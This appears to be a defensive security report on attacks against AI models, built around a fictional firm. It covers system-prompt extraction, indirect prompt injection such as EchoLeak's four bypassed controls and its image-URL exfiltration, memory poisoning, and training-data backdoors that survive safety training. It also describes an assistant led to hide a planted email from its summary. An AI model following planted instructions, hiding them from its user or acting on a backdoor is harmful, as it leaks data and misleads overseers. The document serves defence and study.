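Researchers took 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to extract the code, and an attempt counted as successful only if the exact code appeared in an answer. Seventeen models were unusable for the test, and the agent obtained the code from 296 of the other 346 (86%). Most of the successful attacks took a single message, often a request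 to translate or reword the instructions. At one stage the agent ran unsupervised for about five and a half hours and extracted the code from 59 more models.

The other 50 models did not reveal the code, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, which were among the newest at the time. After the easier models had revealed theirs, the researcher directed the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations and got only one more code. This is real progress on the failures that Wei and colleagues described, but it does not refute their argument about scale, because developers have changed how they train models as well as their size. Newer models were also not always more resistant, since GPT-5 did not reveal the code but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did.

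The 50 are not necessarily safe. Serpa and colleagues state that a failed attack shows only that their attempts failed, and a stronger attacking agent might have found an attack that worked. The exact-match rule also missed partial and encoded leaks. Other parts of the test may have overstated the risk. One success in many attempts was enough to count a model as broken, and the code the models had to protect had no meaning. A model might be less likely to reveal something labelled as a customer's card number, but they did not test this.

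Zheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 41 commercial models, but that figure is much weaker evidence. They usually had no original prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar answers. Only 2% of the results were verbatim, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and some generic principles, which a model might well produce without a hidden prompt. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, some persistently, so a consistent answer can still be false.

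Their controlled experiment is more informative. They gave four models known system prompts and measured how close the extracted text was in meaning to the originals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | No protection | "Do not reveal" instruction | Detailed description of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
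| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The simple instruction, which most developers would think of first, reduced the average by 6%, though the score on Claude rose slightly. Describing the attacks in detail reduced the average by 18.4%. Even two unrelated sets of instructions for an assistant would have something in common, so these scores are not percentages of the prompt.

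Long system prompts are harder to steal. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran an existing attack on prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens, and the extracted copies got steadily worse as the prompts became longer and more structured. Hiding the model's intermediate reasoning and tool calls from the user also made extraction harder. Li and colleagues then built an attack for these conditions that recovered more than earlier ones. Complexity therefore gives some protection against existing attacks, but developers can't count on it to stop new ones.

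They also found that word overlap is a flawed way to score stolen prompts. It gave a high score to a text that reversed the original prompt's meaning by adding "refuse to" throughout, and a low score to one that kept the meaning in different words. Auditors should therefore check which measure produced a low leakage score.

A stolen prompt may also help with the next attack. Li and colleagues measure this benefit as the attack success rate with the stolen prompt minus the rate without it. On agents, their method increased the benefit by an average of 30.5% over earlier extraction methods. Amit's attacker similarly used the payment rule he had learned to work out which record to invent.

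Brackwell can reasonably put its house style and a description of the assistant's job in the system prompt, because little harm would result if an employee got the assistant to reveal them. The password for the mail tool belongs in the software that calls the tool, where the model never sees it. The highest price Brackwell will pay a supplier should also stay out of the prompt, particularly if suppliers will ever talk to the assistant.

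## Indirect prompt injection, where a third party is the attacker

A stranger without an account at Brackwell can't type into the assistant, but he can email Ines and wait for the assistant to read his message. If the attack works, he gains far more than a dishonest employee would, because he starts with no access and ends up directing an assistant that has all of Ines's access.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) founded the study of this attack with *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker only has to control something the application will retrieve, and they used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its own rules. Most of the techniques that Vassilev and colleagues list under indirect prompt injection come from that paper.

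### From a planted email to a leaked contract

The attacker first plants text where the assistant will read it. He can reach Ines's mailbox with just her email address, but a web page works only if he can also lead the assistant to it. He may hide the text from human readers, encode it, or plant a short instruction that sends the model to a second page for the rest. Brackwell's mail server keeps a copy of every email, so the company can compare what a person would see on screen with what the model will receive. A large difference is worth checking, although ordinary newsletters also contain hidden text. Brackwell can't see the text on a web page until the assistant fetches it.

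The assistant then has to read the text. It will if Ines asks for a summary of the morning's mail. If the assistant finds relevant messages by searching, the attacker has to guess what Ines will ask and write an email that resembles her question. Brackwell can log which emails, documents and pages enter the context for each request, and who wrote them. Without this log, an investigator might discover that a contract had left the company but not which message had caused it.

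Next, the model has to treat the text as an instruction. The attacker needs wording that gets past any filter and then overcomes the model's training to ignore instructions in data. A defender can observe very little at this stage, because the context contains the same email whether the model ignores it or obeys it, and only the model's next output differs. If Brackwell has saved the context, an investigator can remove the email, rerun the request several times in a test copy of the system, and see whether the suspicious action disappears.

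The attacker can trigger an action only if the assistant has permission to perform it. To steal data, the attacker also needs a channel out of the company. Brackwell's assistant provides both. Tool calls are the easiest thing to monitor because each one is an explicit request that ordinary software carries out. If Ines asked only for a summary and the log shows an attachment going to an unknown address, something is wrong.

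The attacker may also include an instruction to leave his email out of the summary Ines asked for, so that she doesn't notice the attack. She might find the extra message in her sent mail, but Brackwell shouldn't rely on that. Brackwell needs the software, rather than the model, to record tool calls, because the model's account may leave out what the attacker had it do.

### What a planted instruction can do

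Vassilev and colleagues sort the effects by the kind of harm. The table gives their codes, with examples from Brackwell.

| Harm | Techniques | At Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.016) | Starting a long task before the real one (.017), declaring a tool off limits, or altering the output so that later steps fail | A shared document tells the assistant that it may not search the web |
| Integrity (.027) | Giving false summaries, hiding sources, promoting a product or a fraudulent site, or hijacking an agent | The assistant leaves a penalty clause out of its summary of a contract |
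| Privacy | Leaking material from connected resources (.039), or persuading the user to reveal something and passing it on (.036) | The assistant sends a stranger the contract, or asks Ines for a detail that he wants |

NIST's .016 and .017 appear in the chapter on indirect prompt injection but not in the index.

An attack can persist after the request that triggered it. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker adds text to the database that a retrieval system searches, so that the model gives a chosen answer to particular questions. The text must rank high enough to enter the model's context and then lead the model to that answer. Vassilev and colleagues also describe Phantom, a later method that used a single poisoned document for several different aims. Neural Exec uses optimisation to find trigger phrases that still work after a retrieval system has split a document into pieces and filtered them.

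An outside partner could add a page to Brackwell's shared documents that gives the wrong bank details for a supplier. The page would reach every employee who asked how to pay that supplier, whereas a malicious email reaches only one mailbox. Vassilev and colleagues call this technique "knowledge base poisoning". Unlike data poisoning, it leaves the model unchanged, so Brackwell could end the attack by deleting the page.

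Deleting the source doesn't help if the assistant has a memory. Some agents save notes during one conversation and load them into later ones. Suppose Brackwell adds this feature, and a planted email gets the assistant to save a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. The note will enter Ines's later conversations without the email that produced it, possibly in a part of the context that the model treats as more trustworthy than email. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research on attacks that spread through memory and handoffs between agents. Brackwell should store each note's origin with it, so that an investigator who finds a malicious email can also find everything the assistant saved after reading it.

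A planted instruction can also copy itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe a worm that spreads through an email telling an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. The expected number of new infections from each infected assistant is roughly the number of contacts, times the share of them with a vulnerable assistant, times the chance that the attack works on each. With 200 contacts, a 10% share and a 5% chance, that is 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, the point above which an outbreak grows. These figures are invented, but they show how an attack that rarely succeeds could still spread when an assistant can send mail by itself. If users had to approve outgoing messages, the worm could spread only through those who approved its emails.

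### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and only an organisation's own staff can use it. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker could take anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat history, the documents it had just retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot answered questions by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, so what leaked depended partly on what the user had asked. For example, a question about salaries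 could bring salary documents into the context. The attacker used the email to instruct the model to pick out the most sensitive information it found.

The attacker also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email without knowing what anyone would ask. Aim Labs wrote a long email divided into sections, each titled as a guide to an everyday office subject, such as leave or onboarding new staff, and put the same malicious instructions in every section. Retrieval systems commonly split long texts into pieces and index each one separately, so a single email could match many questions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". Aim Labs didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics.

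Microsoft already had several controls in place, and the attack got past four of them.

| Control | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | Keep prompt injections away from the model | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link removal | Delete outside links from Copilot's answers | The control missed an alternative way of writing links in Markdown, a notation for formatting text |
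| List of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown servers | One approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request |
| References to sources | Show the user which documents lay behind an answer | The email told its reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the planted instructions made it write an answer containing an image, with the stolen information in the image's web address. Browsers load images automatically, so as soon as the answer appeared, the browser requested the image from the Teams service. Teams then contacted the attacker's server, which recorded the address with the data in it.

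An earlier version of the attack used a link that the user had to follow, and another went through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, and required the user to accept an invitation. The Teams route removed both steps, so the user didn't have to click anything. Although this made the attack "zero-click", it began only when a question to Copilot brought the email into the context. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) therefore includes in its threat model that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. The user would have seen at most something like a broken image. The company's network logs would probably have shown a request to Microsoft, which is normal in an office that uses Teams.

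Reddy and Gujral date the first partial fixes to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, and Microsoft reported no known use of the attack against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips alternative links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some situations. These changes block routes the attack used but don't fix the underlying weakness. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the attack, which matters when a standard places all the responsibility on the company that deploys an assistant.

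*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, so an auditor comparing severity scores should check who assigned them. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection was "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production AI system. That is an overstatement, because only researchers demonstrating the attack are known to have used it. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into a link. Ravia makes a narrower and more convincing claim, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or could steal only very limited data, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

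A related attack, ShadowLeak, was even harder for the victim's company to see. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and can connect to a Gmail account. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with the data in it. The agent made this request from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the logs of the user's browser or the company's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that OpenAI fixed this in early August 2025, after a report in June, and that there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims. A company that connects its mail to such a service needs to ask the provider which activity logs it can get.

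### What researchers have found on the open web

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak show that researchers could steal data from widely used products. Most of the published evidence on whether criminals are doing the same comes from searches of public web pages. These searches can establish that someone planted an instruction, but showing that it caused harm would also require evidence that a deployed system read and followed it.

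Google ran the broadest search, using Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most matches in a simple search were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and requests that AI systems stay away from a site. One website tried to lure AI systems to a page of text that never finished loading.

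Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several pages with commands to delete a user's files. Most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and the researchers saw little use of the advanced methods that security specialists had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The search also missed unfamiliar wordings and most social media.

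The security company Forcepoint published its own findings the same week in April 2026, in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten pages with planted instructions. One page contains a payment link and directions for sending $5,000, and another has a command to delete what may be a directory of backups. Most of the text is hidden in comments in the page's code, in metadata, or in type too small or faint to read.

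Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he names no victim and gives no example of an agent that followed the instructions. Some of the ten look like jokes or self-promotion. One page has an instruction to write a poem about corn, another has an instruction to credit the site's owner and mention cows in AI summaries, and a third has its instruction under a label containing the words "AI funnies". Sewani suggests the label is a disguise, but it may be accurate. He also takes similar text on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but people could also have copied a joke from each other.

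Better evidence of criminal intent comes from an advertisement that Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, first reported in December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments also contained hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. The seller had an obvious motive, since the scam had to pass an automated check to reach customers. Even so, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* states that the team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in actual use. Unit 42 bases its ratings of attacks, including "critical", on what the attacker hoped to do, partly because defenders have so little information about which techniques work.

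Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which reached the press in July 2026, also tests models on the pages it describes. The first site posed as software documentation and used search keywords to attract coding agents. Its hidden text and metadata contained instructions to buy a $3 licence key, by card or in cryptocurrency, to fix an error. In a sealed test environment with no real money, an agent with unlimited permission to spend made the payment when running on 4 of the 26 models tested. The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models accepted it as genuine in some conditions, but none did when also shown the real site.

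These results came from Zscaler's own tests, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received payments for larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also showed the same payment options to human visitors, and the report does not establish that any user's agent paid.

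Secondary accounts can lose this distinction. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported resulted in financial losses. The summary is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD says the monitor doesn't represent its official views. Anyone who counted such entries as confirmed losses would get the wrong total. An incident register should have separate fields for the planted text, the system that read it, the action that followed and the loss, and the last three should stay empty until there is evidence for them.

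The public evidence is therefore stronger that people are planting instructions, sometimes for money, than that many are succeeding. All four companies sell security or AI products, so they have some reason to emphasise the threat. But web searches would miss the attacks that should worry Brackwell most. An email to Ines never appears in a public archive, and a successful theft might leave traces only in logs that nobody has examined. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. That seems likely, because an agent that can reliably make a payment for its owner is also more useful to a thief.

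### Task tampering

An attacker can leave Ines's request alone and change the facts or rules the assistant uses to carry it out, which Zhang and colleagues call task tampering. In one of their examples, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer claims in the submitted evidence that the correct amount is $1,074.99. If the agent pays the higher amount, the buyer steals $175, even though the agent has done the job it was given with the right tool.

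Instruction-like wording doesn't reliably distinguish such attacks from harmless text. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the malicious commands it discusses. That instruction comes from a third party, but most users would want it obeyed. Zhang and colleagues instead define an indirect prompt injection as content that attempts to influence a decision its source isn't authorised to determine. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer from the buyer would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

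The researchers built 90 cases in simulated workplaces, software projects and online marketplaces, and ran them on five models. Within each case, they kept the harmful outcome the same and changed what the planted text misrepresented. The table shows the attacks' average success rate with no defence and with a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it.

| What the text misrepresents | In the refund case | No defence | With the filter |
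|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should pay the higher amount | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule | Company policy adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The options | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | The recorded amount excludes repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | The authorised total is the higher amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

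In tests on two of the models, the filter completely removed 78–85% of the attacks that told the agent what to do, but only 26–34% of those that misstated what a figure meant or the current state of affairs. A false statement about an amount looks like the ordinary data an agent needs. The gap remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to be harder to detect.

Restricting the agent's tools helped even less. A defence that checks each tool call against a policy allowed 15.4% of attacks to succeed overall, compared with 17.0% without a defence. The agent in the refund case has to be able to issue refunds, so the policy permits that tool, and the agent can learn the amount only while it works. A vendor that tests its product only against planted commands could therefore report much better protection than its customers will get.

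The success rates don't transfer directly to Brackwell. The five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, are older than the current leading models. Zhang and colleagues also made sure that each attack concerned a decision the agent would face, while a real attacker has to guess. On the other hand, their user requests stated which source the agent should rely on, which people rarely do. Ines would ask for the delivery date and assume that the assistant knew where to look.

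Authority is also hard to judge, even for people. Two reviewers who checked an initial set of 111 cases agreed 98.2% of the time on whether accepting the planted text would cause the specified harm, but only 84.7% of the time on the authority condition. The researchers revised or discarded the disputed cases. A company that adopts this definition will have to write down who decides what, or its staff will disagree about which incidents count.

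It does help with the altered delivery date, which NIST's usage and the definition by Liu and colleagues classify differently. A supplier is entitled to tell Ines when it expects to deliver, so a false estimate in its email would be misinformation, and she would need another source to discover the lie. The contract sets the date by which the supplier must deliver. If an outside partner changes that date in a shared copy and the assistant repeats the new date, the partner has influenced something he had no right to decide. Brackwell could keep the signed contract where outsiders can't edit it and have the assistant take contractual dates only from there.

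## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

Brackwell can correct a falsified contract, but if a model has already trained on it, the correction doesn't undo the false text's effect on the model's parameters. The company using the model has probably never seen the page the text came from.

### How altered data becomes behaviour

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its parameters, θ, to reduce its average error at predicting the next token. If poisoned text makes up a share ε of the training data, the quantity to reduce is

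(1 − ε) L<sub>clean</sub>(θ) + ε L<sub>poison</sub>(θ),

where each L is the average error on one part of the data. When ε is tiny, the clean text should outweigh the poison wherever the two disagree. But suppose every poisoned document contains an odd string that appears nowhere else, followed by nonsense. The clean text has no bearing on what comes after that string, so training can reduce the error on the poisoned documents at almost no cost elsewhere. The result is a backdoor, with the string as its trigger.

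In model poisoning, the attacker directly changes the model's parameters, θ. For example, an attacker might train a finished model further on their own examples, then offer it for download.

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse overall, so its owner will usually notice a drop in ordinary measures of accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early example in which researchers filled spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to block real messages.

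The damage from this kind of attack depends on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched language models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A value of 50 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

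Δ ≈ Cε<sup>a</sup>,

where C and a varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. The researchers also proved that if the errors vary smoothly with the parameters, a should generally be 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, which is the puzzle their theory tries to explain. In either case, adding clean data dilutes the poison.

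Targeted poisoning is harder to notice. If it affects only answers about one supplier, a tester has to ask about that supplier to find it. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model can answer those questions correctly until the trigger appears. Neither attack has to lower the model's general accuracy, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that a model is free of them.

### Where the poison gets in

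Pre-training data is the most exposed to poisoning, because much of it comes from the public web. Developers choose fine-tuning data more carefully, but they often collect it from large numbers of people. Brackwell's contractor, for instance, may have hired others to label the documents used to adapt the ranking model.

Attackers can also poison the human feedback used to train a model. A dishonest rater could consistently prefer harmful answers when a certain word appears in the request. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such a word became a universal jailbreak, causing the model to answer many different harmful requests.

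A company that builds on someone else's base model takes on all of these risks, plus the risk that the supplier is the attacker.

The real cases of poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues list are simpler attacks on systems that kept learning from the public after release. Users corrupted Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016, and attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. None involves a large language model poisoned in pre-training, so the evidence for that threat comes from experiments.

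### Buying part of a dataset

Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. Once a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the downloader see different content.

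"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined which domains in ten datasets had expired and what they would cost to buy. By buying expired domains for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had already lapsed.

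To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested whether an attacker who controls the pictures but not the captions could still do harm. In a private copy of LAION-400M they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

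Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and found one match, a domain reseller showing advertisements.

Text collections have a similar weakness. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead, copying its articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They did not account for the bans and rate limits that would hinder an attempt on that scale.

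However, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). The paper instead examines text that outsiders can insert into other people's web pages.

### The 250-document study

Whether poisoning is a practical threat to a large language model depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

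Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half or double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

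Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from a real document, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at every model size by the end of training. The effect was weakest in the smallest model, although poisoned documents made up a larger share of its training data than of any other model's.

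The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion. The share is therefore

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

That is about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

If the number of poisoned documents needed stays near 250, one person can write enough for a model of any size, and a larger corpus only gives the attacker more places to put them. Even 6.5% of Wikipedia's small share of the training data would be more than enough, since it would come to more than 40,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. Under the older assumption, an attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's data would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens,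 the number would be 6.5 million documents, so the developers with the most data would have been the safest.

The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the harder part, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. If one planted page in 100 survived the developer's crawling and filtering, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Defenders should estimate how many planted pages would survive, rather than rely on the size of the corpus for protection.

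Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same pattern.

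These results leave large gaps. The main experiment tested only whether poisoned data could make models produce gibberish, which is disruptive but doesn't steal data, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested harmful requests only during fine-tuning. Nobody showed that 250 web pages could make a model leak files or write insecure code, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found such behaviour harder to implant. The researchers also didn't put their poisoned models through the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model receives before release.

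### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Ordinary training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Safety training does not always remove backdoors, according to two 2024 studies summarised by Souly and colleagues. Zhang and others (not the group that studied task tampering) found that a backdoor planted during pre-training, which made models produce gibberish, survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and others found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but they had added the backdoors after pre-training. Neither study tested whether poisoned web text could make a finished agent take a harmful action.

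In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This later training had three stages: examples to imitate, preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and rewards for completing tasks correctly. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, which would change the attack without any further change to the model.

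The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read them. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which could already be on the victim's computer. The table shows the share of requests for which the finished agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare punctuation |
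|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the file path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It was low before the first stage because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. A buyer who tested only the base model could have judged it safe, and the backdoor would have appeared once fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent.

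Allowing 32 attempts may make the attack look more reliable than it is. An average success rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure, although the true average could be much higher. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The amount of poison was also large. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times the amount in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. But every model in the study was trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether the absolute amount of poison or its share of the training data matters for this kind of behaviour. The models are also far smaller than the ones companies now rent, and a commercial developer's later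 training is probably longer and more varied. The study does show that clean fine-tuning can't be relied on to undo the poisoning. The success rate rose with model size in every set-up, so the results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

### What each check finds

**Dataset hashes.** A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different code. The publisher of an image dataset can record a hash of every picture, and the downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. This completely stops split-view poisoning that happens after the publisher computes the hashes, but it can't detect earlier poison. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the datasets began publishing hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

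The check also discards images that have changed harmlessly. The researchers compared one dataset with its original copy from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those still matched, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded their pictures. A looser hash that tolerates such edits would keep more images, but an attacker can design a different picture that still matches.

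Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, because the malicious edit is already in the official snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours, or holding each copy back until trusted editors have had time to correct it. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a random order would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) from a malicious edit, though an attacker could still choose an article that volunteers rarely check.

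**Filtering.** Developers can look for training examples that differ from the rest, or remove those that reduce a model's accuracy. This works best against crude or plentiful poison. A filter for unreadable text would probably have caught the documents full of random tokens. It would be much less likely to catch Hu and colleagues' best poison, which stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine repair. These documents usually worked better than sample conversations showing the attack. A filter based on falling accuracy would miss them because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

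Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that poisoning can survive defences that work on the data.

Unlike filtering, voting can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change the answer. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes the most common answer. One poisoned example can change only one model's vote, which narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so an attacker with 250 examples can't overturn a lead of more than 500. But a lead that large requires more than 500 models, which might be feasible for a small classifier but isn't for a large language model.

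**Provenance records** show where each part of the data came from, who handled it and which version went into which model. They can expose an unexpected source or an unexplained change, but they miss poisoned data from a trusted source, such as an honest contractor with one dishonest employee. They are most useful after an incident. If Brackwell found a backdoor in its ranking model, it could use the records to identify which batch of examples to examine and whether another model had used the same batch. Signatures and component inventories serve a similar purpose for finished files, but a valid signature does not show what the model learned.

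**Trigger detection.** One approach searches for a small pattern that reliably pushes a model's answers towards the same wrong result. It can recover a fixed trigger, such as a patch in the corner of a photograph. Most of the methods that Vassilev and colleagues review were designed for image classifiers. The search is harder in a language model, where the tester may not know the trigger or the behaviour it causes. A second approach monitors for suspicious strings during use. It might catch a run of rare punctuation marks but miss a trigger that looks ordinary, such as a file path containing a company's name.

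**Interpretability methods.** Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for features that seem to belong to a backdoor. In principle, this could find a trigger that no tester thought to try. Vassilev and colleagues list the approach as proposed rather than proven, and a clean result wouldn't rule out a backdoor. A related technique trains a second model to tell poisoned models from clean ones, but it needs thousands of example models.

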